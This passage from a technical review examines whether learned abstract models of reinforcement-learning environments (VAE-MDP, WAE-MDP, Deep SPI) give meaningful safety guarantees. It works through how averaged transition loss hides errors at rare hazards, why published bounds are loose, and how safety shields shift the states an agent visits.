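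If the engineer has n visits to a state and uses the observed frequencies as the model, its expected score on the same data is 1 − 1/n times a perfect model's score. The reduction is negligible after a thousand visits but large after two or three, and a learned abstraction can have many rarely visited states. The largest abstraction in the paper on Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs (WAE-MDPs) by Delgrange and colleagues has 16,384 states and three actions, or 49,152 state-action combinations. The calculation above used 21,911 steps, so more than half of the combinations could not occur even once in a test of that size.

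Fresh data are especially important for VAE-MDP. The WAE-MDP paper reports that VAE-MDP often learned poor transition probabilities, which could be improved by collecting more data afterwards and counting transitions. The data used for those counts are also training data, so testing requires another set.

Choosing between models also increases the amount of test data needed. If an engineer scores 1,000 versions of a model on the same test data and keeps the best, that version may have scored best by luck. Dividing δ by 1,000 covers all the versions at once and raises the number of steps needed from 14,979 to 49,518. The increase is modest, but the engineer has to plan for it before the test. The rule for when to stop also has to be planned, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for a number of steps chosen in advance. The hierarchical-controller paper instead suggests collecting data until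 a criterion based on the current estimates is met. One valid alternative is to check only at set times and divide δ among the checks.

### Estimating the reset frequency

The published bound on the gap at the start of an episode, L_P/(ξ(reset)(1 − γ)), contains a second unknown, ξ(reset), which one can estimate as the share of steps that the agent spends in the reset state. The 2024 version of the paper requires a known lower bound on this share, which a time limit in the simulator can provide. The proof in that version contains an algebraic error in adding the error probabilities of the two estimates, so the sample size it gives is too small. The 2025 version by Delgrange and colleagues corrects this by allowing each estimate an error probability of δ/2.

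The correct formula requires many steps, because a small error in a small denominator has a large effect. For the delivery robot, with an estimated loss of 0.00212, a reset frequency of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a margin of 0.05 requires about 108 billion steps. The bound would then be 21.2 plus the margin, which is too large to be useful.

The telescoping bound for tasks that end with the episode is easier to estimate. L_P/ξ(reset) is the expected total error over one episode, so one can add up the scores within each episode and average the totals, without estimating the reset frequency separately. The episodes are also independent. The robot meets only one uncertain step per episode, so its total never exceeds 1, and 600 episodes give a margin of 0.05. The expected total is 0.212, so the bound on the gap is about 0.26. The true gap is 0.049, so the bound is loose but still informative. In an environment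 where every step is uncertain, the total could reach 100, and Hoeffding's inequality would require 10,000 times as many episodes for the same margin.

### Losses in the control tasks

In 2022, Delgrange and colleagues tested VAE-MDP on five standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). They trained five instances for each task, with abstractions of 512 to 65,536 states. The simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals, and the reward loss was low. The transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 for most instances, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005.

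Multiplying these losses by γ/(1 − γ) gives upper bounds on the average difference in values. The paper leaves out this factor, which is below 1 only if γ is below ½, and presents the losses themselves as the bounds. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8.

Some of the loss came from VAE-MDP encoding each abstract state as a string of bits and predicting each bit independently. The WAE-MDP paper gives an example with a starting state, one goal state and two unsafe states. From the start, the process moves to the goal with probability ½ and to each unsafe state with probability ¼. The best model with independent bits assigns the two unsafe states a total probability of only ¼, half the true value, and assigns ⅜ to bit strings that correspond to no state. Its distance from the true distribution is 9/16, which training cannot reduce without distorting the probabilities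 of the individual bits. WAE-MDP removes this limitation by letting each bit depend on the previous ones.

The table shows the 2023 results for WAE-MDP. The predicted failure value is the model's discounted probability that the agent fails before the episode ends. Failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, and in the other tasks it means not reaching the goal or not staying in a safe region. The last column is γL_P/(1 − γ) at γ = 0.99.

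| Task | Abstract states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Predicted failure value | Bound on the average value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

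All of these bounds are far above 1, so none of them is informative. For example, the model predicts that the car never fails to climb the hill, but the bound does not support that prediction. Even for LunarLander, which has the smallest loss, the bound is below 1 only when γ is below about 0.88, which means the agent looks fewer than nine steps ahead. The reward losses are much better, since on their own they would add only 0.5 to 3.5 to the bound on the expected return, which can range from −50 to 50 with the paper's scaling of rewards.

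On most of these tasks, nearly all of the large measured transition loss is real rather than excess in the estimate. The standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum are deterministic between resets, so the estimate has almost no excess. A likely source of the loss is the coarseness of the abstraction. Suppose a cart takes ten steps to cross the region covered by one abstract state. The abstract state doesn't record how far the cart has got, so the model gives a probability of 0.1 to leaving at each step. Its error is 0.1 on nine steps and 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18, even though it predicts the average crossing time correctly.

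### Losses in the navigation tasks

The hierarchical-controller experiments used a harder environment, a grid of nine rooms with 20 × 20 cells each and eleven moving adversaries. Delgrange and colleagues trained one policy for each direction in which the agent might leave a room. The 2025 version added eight rooms in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, where the agent sees images and adversaries attack it. The estimated transition losses, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, were:

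| Exit | Grid world (2024) | ViZDoom (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.504 | 0.320 |
| Left | 0.778 | 0.449 |
| Up | 0.496 | 0.379 |
| Down | 0.481 | 0.481 |

At γ = 0.99 the bounds on the average value gap range from 31.7 to 77.0, so they are uninformative too. The excess may be large here because some adversaries move at random. If a single adversary chooses among four equally likely moves and the abstraction records which one it made, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.75. We therefore can't tell from a loss of 0.5 whether the model is good.

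The 2025 paper also compares predicted and observed values for the complete controller, which combines the four policies to cross many rooms. In ViZDoom the predictions were close. The predicted discounted success probability was 0.242 with 8 adversaries (0.234 observed), 0.165 with 14 (0.167 observed) and 0.087 with 20 (0.069 observed).

In the grid world, the predictions were far off. With nine rooms and three lives, the model predicted a discounted value of 0.434, and the observed discounted value was 0.010. These two values are the ones to compare, but Delgrange and colleagues describe the grid-world predictions as consistent with the observations because they lie between the observed discounted value and the undiscounted success rate, which was 0.70 in this case. Most of the error seems to be in how long the agent takes to succeed. A value of 0.434 implies that the agent typically arrives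 within about 83 steps, while the observed figures correspond to successes after roughly 420 steps.

These comparisons average only 30 runs of the controller, and errors in predicting how the agent enters each room may contribute to the gap. Still, the model was accurate in one environment and wrong by a factor of more than 40 in the other, and the bounds were far too loose to rule out either result.

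## Why a small average loss leaves rare states unconstrained

The transition losses in the control and navigation tasks were too large to guarantee anything about the predictions. Even a very small loss does not guarantee accurate predictions in every state. The delivery robot's transition loss is only 0.00049, but its model predicts a 1% risk of falling at the dock edge, where the true risk is 50%.

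### How averaging dilutes an error

The argument rests on three premises:

1. The transition loss weights the error at each state and action by how often the policy goes there.
2. The total variation distance (TV) is never more than 1. A region that takes up a share p of the steps therefore adds at most p to the loss, however wrong the model is there.
3. A competent policy spends little time in or near unsafe states, because training has steered it away from them.

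A model can therefore be completely wrong about the states that lead to accidents and still have a loss close to zero.

At the dock edge p is 0.001, so the error of 0.49 adds 0.00049 to the average loss. An error of 0.054 at the ramp's dangerous step, which makes up 0.9% of all steps, would add about the same amount. Training minimizes the average loss, and correcting either error would lower it about equally.

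The dilution gets stronger as the policy improves. If further training reduces the robot's visits to the dock edge from one episode in ten to one in 1,000, the loss falls to 0.0000049, a hundredth of its former value, even though the model's errors are unchanged.

The third premise has exceptions. The ramp is both dangerous and common. A car on a two-lane road is always about a second away from a head-on collision, so the states near an accident are ordinary ones. But drivers rarely steer into the other lane, so the average gives that action little weight too, which matters for shields.

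Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured dilution in a small chess variant with an added rule: if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. An agent chose its moves by searching ahead in a program that simulated the game without this rule. Competent players reach the limit in about 43% of games, and a game lasts 52 moves on average, so the rule affects at most one position in about 120. The program's predictions were correct for at least 98% of the positions in the agent's own play. In a deterministic game the transition loss is the share of wrong predictions, so this corresponds to a loss of about 0.02 or less. Over 2,400 games the agent scored 0.404 against an opponent that accounted for the rule, while two agents that both accounted for it were almost even, at 0.495.

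Dilution is not inevitable, and it was hard to produce in the same experiments. In small games with complete rules, no program passed a test on random games and then proved wrong in competent play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín checked all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect a search. Six other candidate rules also failed as examples of dilution, because the rare ones hardly affected the results and the important ones came up often enough in random games for a test to catch them. But unlike the rules of a game, hazards become rare when a policy is trained to be safe.

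### A bound for a single state

The average bound does say something about individual states. The argument that limited the gap at the reset state to G/ξ(reset), where G is the average gap, works for any other state too. Inserting the bound on G gives

g(s) ≤ γL_P/((1 − γ)ξ(s)).

At γ = 0.99 the bound on G is 0.0485. The dock edge has ξ(s) = 0.001, so the bound there is 0.0485/0.001 = 48.5, which is uninformative. The global loss gives the same figure, because the whole loss comes from this one state.

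The bound drops below 1 only for states that take up more than 4.85% of the steps, which is almost five visits per 100-step episode. A robot that passes each place once per episode has no such states.

Delgrange and colleagues use the factor 1/ξ(s) to check the embedding φ. In the VAE-MDP paper, they take two real states s₁ and s₂ that share an abstract state. Each real value differs from the shared model value by at most the single-state bound, so

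|v(s₁) − v(s₂)| ≤ γL_P/(1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂)).

The aim is to show that φ has not merged states that behave differently. Suppose φ merges a dry ramp that takes up 0.9% of the steps with a wet one that takes up 0.1%. With the robot's transition loss, the bound is 0.0485 × (1/0.009 + 1/0.001), or about 54, which is large enough to allow the two ramps to behave as differently as any two states can. Gelada and colleagues, who proved an earlier version, conclude only that the representation is good for pairs of states that the policy visits often. Delgrange and colleagues state more broadly in the WAE-MDP paper that when the losses are small, all states with the same representation behave similarly. For a rare state, the bound guarantees this only if the loss is small compared with the state's share of the steps.

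Part of the looseness is avoidable. For tasks that end with the episode, the telescoping argument also works from the middle of an episode. Let q(s) be the probability that an episode reaches s. The expected total error over an episode is L_P/ξ(reset), and at least q(s) times the expected error from s onwards must fit into that total. Hence

g(s) ≤ L_P/(ξ(reset) · q(s)).

This version of the bound divides the loss by the share of episodes that reach a state, instead of the share of steps. For the dock edge, it gives 0.049/0.1 = 0.49, which is exactly the model's error there. It still fails for rare states, because with a loss of 0.049 the bound exceeds 1 for any state that fewer than 4.9% of episodes reach.

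In a continuous space, ξ(s) is zero at every point, so the bound with 1/ξ(s) is undefined, as Delgrange and colleagues note in *Deep SPI*. One can instead bound the average gap inside a region B, which is at most G/ξ(B) if the region takes up a share ξ(B) of the steps. But this again limits only an average, so a region that covers the whole loading dock may have a small average gap while the last ten centimeters before the edge have a large one.

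Another option is to bound how often the gap can be large. The share of steps with a gap above 0.5 is at most G/0.5, or 9.7% for the robot. This bound holds in any space, but it doesn't identify those steps, which could all be next to the edge.

### Regions the data never reach

When an engineer estimates the loss from samples instead of knowing it exactly, the samples may miss some regions entirely. If a region accounts for a share p of the steps, n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After n samples without a visit, the engineer can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the region's share is below 3/n.

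The PAC estimate with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 uses 21,911 steps. A region that none of these steps visits may still account for 0.0137% of steps, or one visit in about 73 episodes. If the robot falls on every visit and the model predicts no falls there, the true failure rate is 1.4 percentage points higher than the prediction, and the samples contain no evidence of the error. The PAC guarantee still holds because its margin of 0.01 is far larger than the region's share of steps. Consecutive steps are not independent, so counting episodes is safer. After n episodes without a visit, the region occurs in at most about 3/n of episodes.

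The model still makes predictions for such a region. The embedding φ maps every real state to some abstract state, so a place the robot has never been gets the transition probabilities of whatever places φ groups it with. A shield that looks up the risk there receives a number with no indication that the robot has never visited that place.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied this in simulated control tasks. In one task, a cart moves along a line and stops if it hits a wall. A model that omits the wall is exact everywhere else. With the wall in its farthest position, only 0.24% of runs with random actions touch it. A test of 100 such runs misses the wall with probability 0.9976¹⁰⁰, or about 79%, and in that case the model gets a perfect score.

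A more capable learner doesn't solve this, because a model with the wall and a model without it fit the same data equally well. Only outside knowledge, such as a written specification, can show which is correct. But outside assumptions can also be wrong, and four of the programs that OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote for these tasks contained an invented stop that the data could not rule out.

When the data included contact with the obstacle, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts at tasks with a single barrier, but failed in all 156 attempts at tasks where the obstacle covered a region of a plane. A few visits to a hazard may therefore not be enough for a model to learn it.

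In smooth systems, a large error in a small region often extends to neighboring states. Suppose that moving the starting state by one unit changes the real and predicted next states by at most L units each. The error, which is the distance between those two next states, then changes by at most 2L per unit. If the error is η at one point, it stays above ε everywhere within a distance of (η − ε)/(2L). With η = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and L = 2, the error stays above 0.1 at every state within 0.1 units of that point.

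The assumption of smoothness fails at walls and edges. A robot one centimeter before an edge stays up, but a centimeter past it the robot falls, so a model can be exact up to the edge and completely wrong beyond it. Even in a smooth system, samples collected by running a policy won't reveal a wide region of error if the policy never enters it.

### The case for the average

If the policy will not change, a rare state matters only as often as the policy reaches it. In the telescoping bound, each state contributes its error multiplied by its expected number of visits per episode. Suppose the robot meets a certain hazard in one episode out of 10,000, passes it in a single step, and has a model that is completely wrong about it. This hazard adds at most 0.01 percentage points of error to the predicted failure rate. An owner who wants to know how often the robot will fall needs this weighting,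 because giving the hazard more weight would exaggerate the danger.

Delgrange and colleagues developed the bounds to compare a policy's behavior in the real environment with its behavior in the model. In the VAE-MDP paper, they explain that this is why they average over the states the policy produces in the real environment. They also distinguish their method, which verifies a policy that has finished training, from shielding, which checks whether exploration is safe.

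For a fixed policy the reply is right, and it also applies to the robot. The dock edge accounts for a gap of 4.9 percentage points in the failure rate, which matches the telescoping bound. The average loss reflected the error's effect on the total, but it didn't show where the error was or how large it was there.

Accidents also differ in severity. Dropping a parcel is a nuisance, but falling on a worker could kill them. The designer can still use the average loss by writing a separate specification for severe accidents, since the same value of L_P applies to both specifications. But the permitted rate of severe accidents will be much lower, and the loss must be small enough to certify that rate.

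### How small the loss has to be

Suppose the owner wants to know the failure rate to within 0.001, or one episode in 1,000. With episodes of 100 steps, the telescoping bound requires L_P ≤ 0.001/100 = 0.00001. The smallest loss in the WAE-MDP experiments, 0.131 for LunarLander, is about 13,000 times larger.

With a margin of 0.00001 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(20)/(2 × 0.00001²), or about 15 billion, independent samples to estimate the loss. Even that many are enough only if the estimated loss is zero, because the margin equals the maximum allowed loss.

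If the estimate is exactly zero, another argument needs far fewer samples. Each sample's score lies between 0 and 1, so the average score L_P can't exceed the probability of a score above zero. After n samples that all score zero, this probability is at most about 3/n, so L_P is too. Showing that L_P is at most 0.00001 takes about 300,000 samples.

In a random environment, however, even a perfect model has a loss above zero. Suppose one step in each episode has a 0.1% chance of a slip and everything else is deterministic. A perfect model's expected loss is 0.002 at that step and 0.00002 when averaged over the whole episode, which is twice the allowance. The simple argument therefore works only where the policy's surroundings are almost deterministic and the model reproduces them almost without error.

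Even then, counting falls takes no more samples. Those 300,000 steps make up 3,000 episodes, and seeing no falls in 3,000 episodes shows directly that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

Counting failures also takes a lot of testing when the permitted rate is very low. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence in a failure rate below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes of ordinary testing. In their example, one accident outweighs the benefit to a car company of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the company would have to drive at least that far before it could show that releasing the car was worthwhile.

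They also trained a simulated humanoid to stand for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of showing no falls. Showing that the rate is below one in 110,000 would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than the training itself. Testers can need fewer episodes if they deliberately seek out difficult situations, but then the data no longer follow ξ.

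### Actions the policy seldom takes

Unlike a verifier, a shield is useful when the agent proposes something dangerous. It would be superfluous if it only approved the actions of a verified policy. It must judge both the dangerous action and the alternatives, and during training the agent has hardly tried many of these actions.

The average loss says little about them. In L_P, the error for action a in state s has the weight ξ(s)π(a | s), so the only limit on that error is

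TV at (s, a) ≤ L_P/(ξ(s)π(a | s)).

The robot passes the top of the ramp in nine episodes out of ten, so ξ(s) = 0.009 there. Suppose it could also turn around there, but did so only once in 1,000 visits. The weight of turning around would be 0.000009, and the bound on the model's error for that action would be 0.00049/0.000009, or about 54. To limit the error to 0.05, L_P would have to be below 0.00000045. A test of 21,911 steps would contain about 0.2 such turns on average, so most tests of that length would contain none. If the robot never turned around there under its policy, the weight would be zero, and the model's error for that action could be any size even if the transition loss were exactly zero.

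This happens in a state the robot visits almost every episode. A shield therefore needs accurate predictions for every action it might allow, and covering the common states well does not guarantee them.

The shield's risk calculation adds to the problem because it assumes the safest available action at every later step, and the lowest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true risk of 0.1, and the model estimates each risk from 20 tries. A given action shows no failures with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 73%. When that happens, the shield treats the state as perfectly safe in calculating the risk of earlier steps, even though none of its actions is. *Deep SPI* gives an example of the same effect with rewards. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes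 a more general form of the effect, in which optimization can favor the actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) distinguishes prediction errors that make a safety filter too cautious from those that make it overconfident in unsafe regions, and treats overconfidence as more dangerous. A robot loses some time if it avoids a safe corridor, but it may fall if it enters an unsafe one. The transition loss treats both errors the same because the distance between two distributions doesn't depend on which is more optimistic.

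The shield in Goodall and Belardinelli's (2023) *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* checks only what the current policy would do. It simulates the policy in a learned model, starting from the current state, and counts how many of the simulated futures break the safety rule. If the estimated risk is too high, a backup policy takes over. This avoids the search for the safest action, but the check must be reliable from any state the agent may reach. Their theorem therefore assumes that the TV between real and modeled transitions is at most ε/n at every state, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the bound is again 0.00001, but it now applies at every state instead of on average. They call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may be enough for it to hold in the states that matter for safety, but a competent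 policy provides the least data for those states.

The cart experiment shows what can happen when a program acts on predictions that the test data did not cover. A small reward lies on the left and a large one on the right, behind the wall. The model without the wall predicts that the cart will coast through to the large reward. A planner using this model drove the cart to the right, where it got stuck against the wall in every episode, while a planner with the correct model went left and collected the small reward. Moving the wall so that random runs hit it less often did not reduce the damage. Aguilar Martín also worked out where in the environment the test data were dense enough to rule out an error of this size, and only about 2% of the planner's queries to the model fell there.

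## How a shield changes the states an agent visits

In the cart experiment, the planner searched its model for reward and reached states that the test data hardly covered. A shield can also lead an agent to such states, even if the agent never consults the model. When the shield blocks an action, the agent takes another one and reaches different states. But the stationary distribution ξ and the transition loss L_P still describe the agent without the shield.

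### Where the blocked probability goes

The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so if the shield blocks an action that the agent took with probability q, that probability has to go to other actions. Shields differ in how they redistribute it.

Suppose a robot drives forward with probability 0.6, turns left with probability 0.3 and turns right with probability 0.1, and the shield blocks driving forward. One rule divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − q, here 0.4, which gives 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right. A robot that keeps drawing actions from its policy until it draws a permitted one follows this rule. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the blocked probability equally among the permitted actions, so left would get 0.6 and right 0.4. The agents of Brorholt and colleagues take the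 permitted action with the highest estimated value, so one of the two turns would get probability 1. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or switch to a fixed fallback controller. Such a controller might brake, which the robot's own policy may never have done.

The share of time the robot spends in a state depends on the shares of the states that lead to it, since ξ(s′) = Σ ξ(s) π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a). A different choice at one junction can therefore change the share of every state the robot can reach from there. The shares of earlier states also change if episodes become longer or shorter, because all shares must add up to 1.

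The shield's risk threshold also affects which states the agent visits. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery cliff next to lava, with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The threshold affects how close to the lava their shield lets the agent go. Changing the threshold therefore changes the state distribution over which the designer should average the model's error.

A shielded agent collects little data about states it can reach only through blocked actions. The agents of Brorholt and colleagues ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose among all actions at random, so they still learn something about the blocked ones. With four actions, an agent takes a given blocked action on 1.25% of its visits to a state. If it can reach another state only by taking three specific blocked actions in a row, it gets there about twice in a million attempts.

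### The shielded robot

At a junction, the delivery robot chooses between the ramp and the dock edge. Suppose its shield has a risk threshold of 0.05 and looks far enough ahead to include both hazards. In the model, the risk is 0.1 for the ramp and 0.01 for the dock edge, so the shield blocks the ramp and every episode passes the dock edge. Episodes now average 20 steps, because that route is a shortcut and half the episodes on it end early in a fall.

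| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that pass the dock edge | 10% | 100% |
| Mean episode length | 100 steps | 20 steps |
| Share of steps at the dock edge | 0.1% | 5% |
| Transition loss L_P | 0.00049 | 0.0245 |
| Predicted failure rate | 9.1% | 1% |
| True failure rate | 14% | 50% |

Both columns use the same model, but its loss is 50 times higher with the shield because the robot passes the edge ten times as often per episode and each episode has a fifth as many steps. The telescoping bound multiplies the loss by the mean episode length, so it rises only tenfold, from 0.049 to 0.49. The bound again equals the gap between the predicted and true failure rates.

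An engineer who measured the loss before switching on the shield would still rely on the figure of 0.00049, and would see the increase only in new data collected under the shield. The predicted failure rate would also make the shield look very effective. If a share d of the episodes takes the dock edge, the true failure rate is 0.1 + 0.4d, while the predicted rate is 0.1 − 0.09d. Each additional tenth of the episodes that the shield diverts therefore raises the true rate by 4 percentage points and lowers the predicted rate by 0.9 points.

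A stricter threshold doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.1 or above, both routes pass and the robot falls in 14% of episodes, as it did without a shield. At any lower threshold, the shield sends it along the dock edge, even at one below 0.01, where neither route passes and the shield allows the one with the lower risk in the model. If the shield used the true probabilities and a threshold of 0.05, neither route would pass, but it would choose the ramp and the failure rate would drop to 10%.

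### Errors that pass the threshold

The dock edge is an invented case, but a shield that treats estimated risks as exact tends to let through errors of this kind. If many routes each have a true risk of 10%, and a model estimates each risk from 20 trial runs, the estimates are right on average. With a threshold of 5%, a route passes if the robot fell at most once in its 20 runs, which happens for 39% of the routes. The average estimate for those routes is 3.4%, but their true risk is 10%.

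If the model overestimates the risk of a harmless route, the shield blocks that route and may push the robot onto a worse one. The robot also stops collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

To guard against estimates that are too low by chance, Galesloot and colleagues compute an interval for each transition probability and base the shield on the least favorable values in the intervals. Actions that are rare in the data have wide intervals, so the shield usually blocks them. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, and in most cases the shield improved both the average result and the average of the ten worst runs, especially with small datasets. On Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

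Such a shield also changes the agent's route, but it steers the agent toward states with plenty of data. The assumptions built into a shield about poorly known states therefore largely determine whether it leads an agent into them.

### Agents trained behind a shield

Brorholt and colleagues show this effect during training. Their agents start without the transition probabilities, and every 1,000 episodes the program estimates them from the agent's runs and computes a new shield. In one environment, an ant has to walk around a predator to reach a goal and may slip toward the predator. Maps of the visited states, each from a single run of 10,000 episodes, show that agents with shields based on worst-case intervals reached the goal along a few narrow paths. An agent without a shield and one whose shield used the true probabilities each covered a wider area around their routes. An agent whose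 shield used single estimates instead of intervals hardly left the area around the start.

In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the worst-case shield did not always produce the safer policy. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected data there. Less familiar states had wider intervals and looked riskier, so later shields kept the agent on that route even if a safer one existed.

When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random exploration to actions the shield permitted, agents eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in the ant's world, and in another where the agent flies close to a gravity well, the restriction kept agents from finding better ones, so allowing them to ignore the shield occasionally made a difference.

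The agent's learning shifts the distribution further. In three of the five environments, the reward dropped after the first update of the shield and then recovered as the agent adapted. Actions the agent had relied on were no longer available, so it was in effect learning in a different environment. The agent also kept collecting data about the same transitions. The model's error, averaged equally over all states and actions, fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards, although the estimates along the agent's route continued to improve.

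### A representation that works on one route

Collecting more data along the agent's usual route can't repair an embedding φ that is adequate only on that route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe in *Bad Habits* how a trained policy can produce such an embedding. In their example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same color at the other end. A trained agent takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, its location reveals the signal's color, so the agent can forget the signal and still choose the correct goal.

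They then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer tell which goal was right, so their returns dropped. Suau and colleagues call the cause "policy confounding" because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and signal. They call the resulting problem "out-of-trajectory generalization" because an agent may have to cope with unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier studies that reported evidence of policy confounding.

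A shield could have the same effect as the ice. Suppose φ keeps only the location, the wrong goal counts as a bad state, and both signals are equally common. Under the trained policy, the model predicts every transition correctly and L_P is zero. If a shield blocks the upper path, the agent takes the lower one in every episode and ends at the purple goal. The model still predicts no failures, but purple is the wrong goal in the half of episodes that begin with a green signal, so the true failure rate is 50%.

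### Two examples from *Deep SPI*

Delgrange and colleagues addressed the out-of-trajectory problem in *Deep SPI* (2025, revised in 2026). SPI stands for safe policy improvement, which means changing a policy with a guarantee that it won't become much worse. "Safe" here refers to the policy's return, not necessarily to avoiding accidents.

The paper's first example has four regions. In region 1, action a₁ eventually leads to region 2, and from there action a₃ leads to region 4, where every step earns a reward of 1. Action a₂ leads from region 1 to region 3, where all rewards are negative. The policy that collects the data almost never takes a₂, so even large model errors in region 3 have almost no effect on L_P and L_R. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there. The best policy in the model therefore always takes a₂, and in the real environment it earns less than the policy that collected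 the data.

A shield would make the same mistake if the model gave a₂ a risk near zero instead of a reward of 20. The shield would permit a₂, and if the model also put the risk of a₁ above the threshold, the shield would force the agent to take a₂.

The other example concerns the embedding. From the initial state, the process moves to s₂ with probability 1 − ε and to s₃ with probability ε, where ε is below ¼. The embedding maps s₂ and s₃ to the same abstract state. Merging them does little harm while the agent nearly always takes a₁, because the two states then have almost the same value. But a₂ gives a reward of 2 in s₂ and −2/ε in s₃. An agent that discovers the reward of 2 and switches to a₂ in the shared abstract state gets (1 − ε) × 2 − ε × 2/ε = −2ε on average.

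Delgrange and colleagues tested this in a maze with two branches, which the agent sees as raw pixels. The agent enters the bottom branch in one episode out of five. Moving up earns a large reward at the end of the top branch but a large penalty at the end of the bottom one. Moving right is acceptable in both. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training method, treated the two end cells as one state and always moved right there, for a return of about 4.8. The *Deep SPI* algorithm distinguished them and reached about 8. A shield that blocked "right" in the merged state could force the agent to always move up there, which would give a return of −1.09.

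### A bound for a policy that has changed

In both examples the policy changes abruptly, so Delgrange and colleagues limit the size of the change. They measure it by the importance ratio π′(a | s)/π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s under the new policy π′ divided by its probability under the old policy π. Let D be the largest ratio over all states and all actions that the old policy takes.

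Their theorem bounds the model's error for the new policy, using only the losses L_P and L_R measured under the old one. For the probability of meeting a specification, let G′ be the average gap between the new policy's real and predicted values, taken over the states that the old policy visits. If D is below 1/γ, then

G′ ≤ γL_P/(1/D − γ).

For D = 1, this is the earlier bound, γL_P/(1 − γ). For expected returns, the numerator becomes L_R + γK_V L_P. In a discrete abstraction, *Deep SPI* sets K_V to twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, which includes the factor of two missing from the earlier paper.

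The proof adapts the one for an unchanged policy:

1. The gap at a state is again at most γ times the error of one transition plus γ times the gap at the next state, but both are now averages over the new policy's actions.
2. The data contain the old policy's actions. One can convert an average from one policy to the other by weighting each action with its importance ratio. No weight exceeds D, so the new average is at most D times the old one.
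3. Now average over ξ, the old policy's stationary distribution. The transition error contributes at most γDL_P. The next state has distribution ξ again, since the old policy now chooses the actions, so its gap contributes at most γDG′.
4. Together, G′ ≤ γDL_P + γDG′. If γD is below 1, solving for G′ gives the theorem. Otherwise the inequality sets no limit on G′.

At γ = 0.99, the largest ratio has to stay below 1.0101, and the bound loosens quickly as the ratio approaches that limit. The table uses the robot's original loss of 0.00049. The table's middle column shows how much probability a shield could remove in a state if it rescales the remaining probabilities.

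| Largest ratio D | Probability removed | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0485 |
| 1.005 | 0.50% | 0.097 |
| 1.009 | 0.89% | 0.45 |
| 1.01 | 0.99% | 4.9 |

The limit is strict because the ratio can compound at every step. If each of the 100 actions on a path becomes 1.0101 times as likely, the whole path becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

To bound the gap at the start of an episode, the theorem again multiplies the average bound by the mean episode length under the old policy and divides by γ. *Deep SPI* also corrects the earlier argument for tasks that end with the episode. It gives the reset state the value of the episode about to begin, and sets that value to zero only when the process reaches the reset state from an episode that is ending.

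A further theorem shows that the new policy's real improvement is at least its improvement in the model minus the possible errors for both policies. With a mild shield (D = 1.005), the robot's L_P would have to be at most 0.0000003 to guarantee that a predicted improvement is accurate to within one percentage point.

The theorem about merged states again holds only on average. It guarantees that two states with the same representation, drawn from the old policy's ξ, have similar values under the new policy with a certain probability. With the robot's loss and an unchanged policy, the values of up to 39% of such pairs could still differ by more than 0.5. The guarantee can therefore miss a rarely visited hazard entirely. The bottom branch of the maze was easier to cover because one episode in five went there.

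### How much a shield may block

If a shield removes probability q in a state and rescales the rest, the ratio of new to old probability is 1/(1 − q) for every permitted action. This ratio is below 1/γ only if q is below 1 − γ. The theorem therefore applies to a shield that removes less than 10% of the probability at γ = 0.9, less than 1% at γ = 0.99, and less than 0.1% at γ = 0.999.

The robot's shield removes 90% of the policy's action probability at the junction, so the ratio for the dock edge is 10. To meet the theorem's condition at γ = 0.99, a shield could raise the share of episodes on the dock edge from 10% to at most 10.1%. That would change the true failure rate by 0.04 percentage points.

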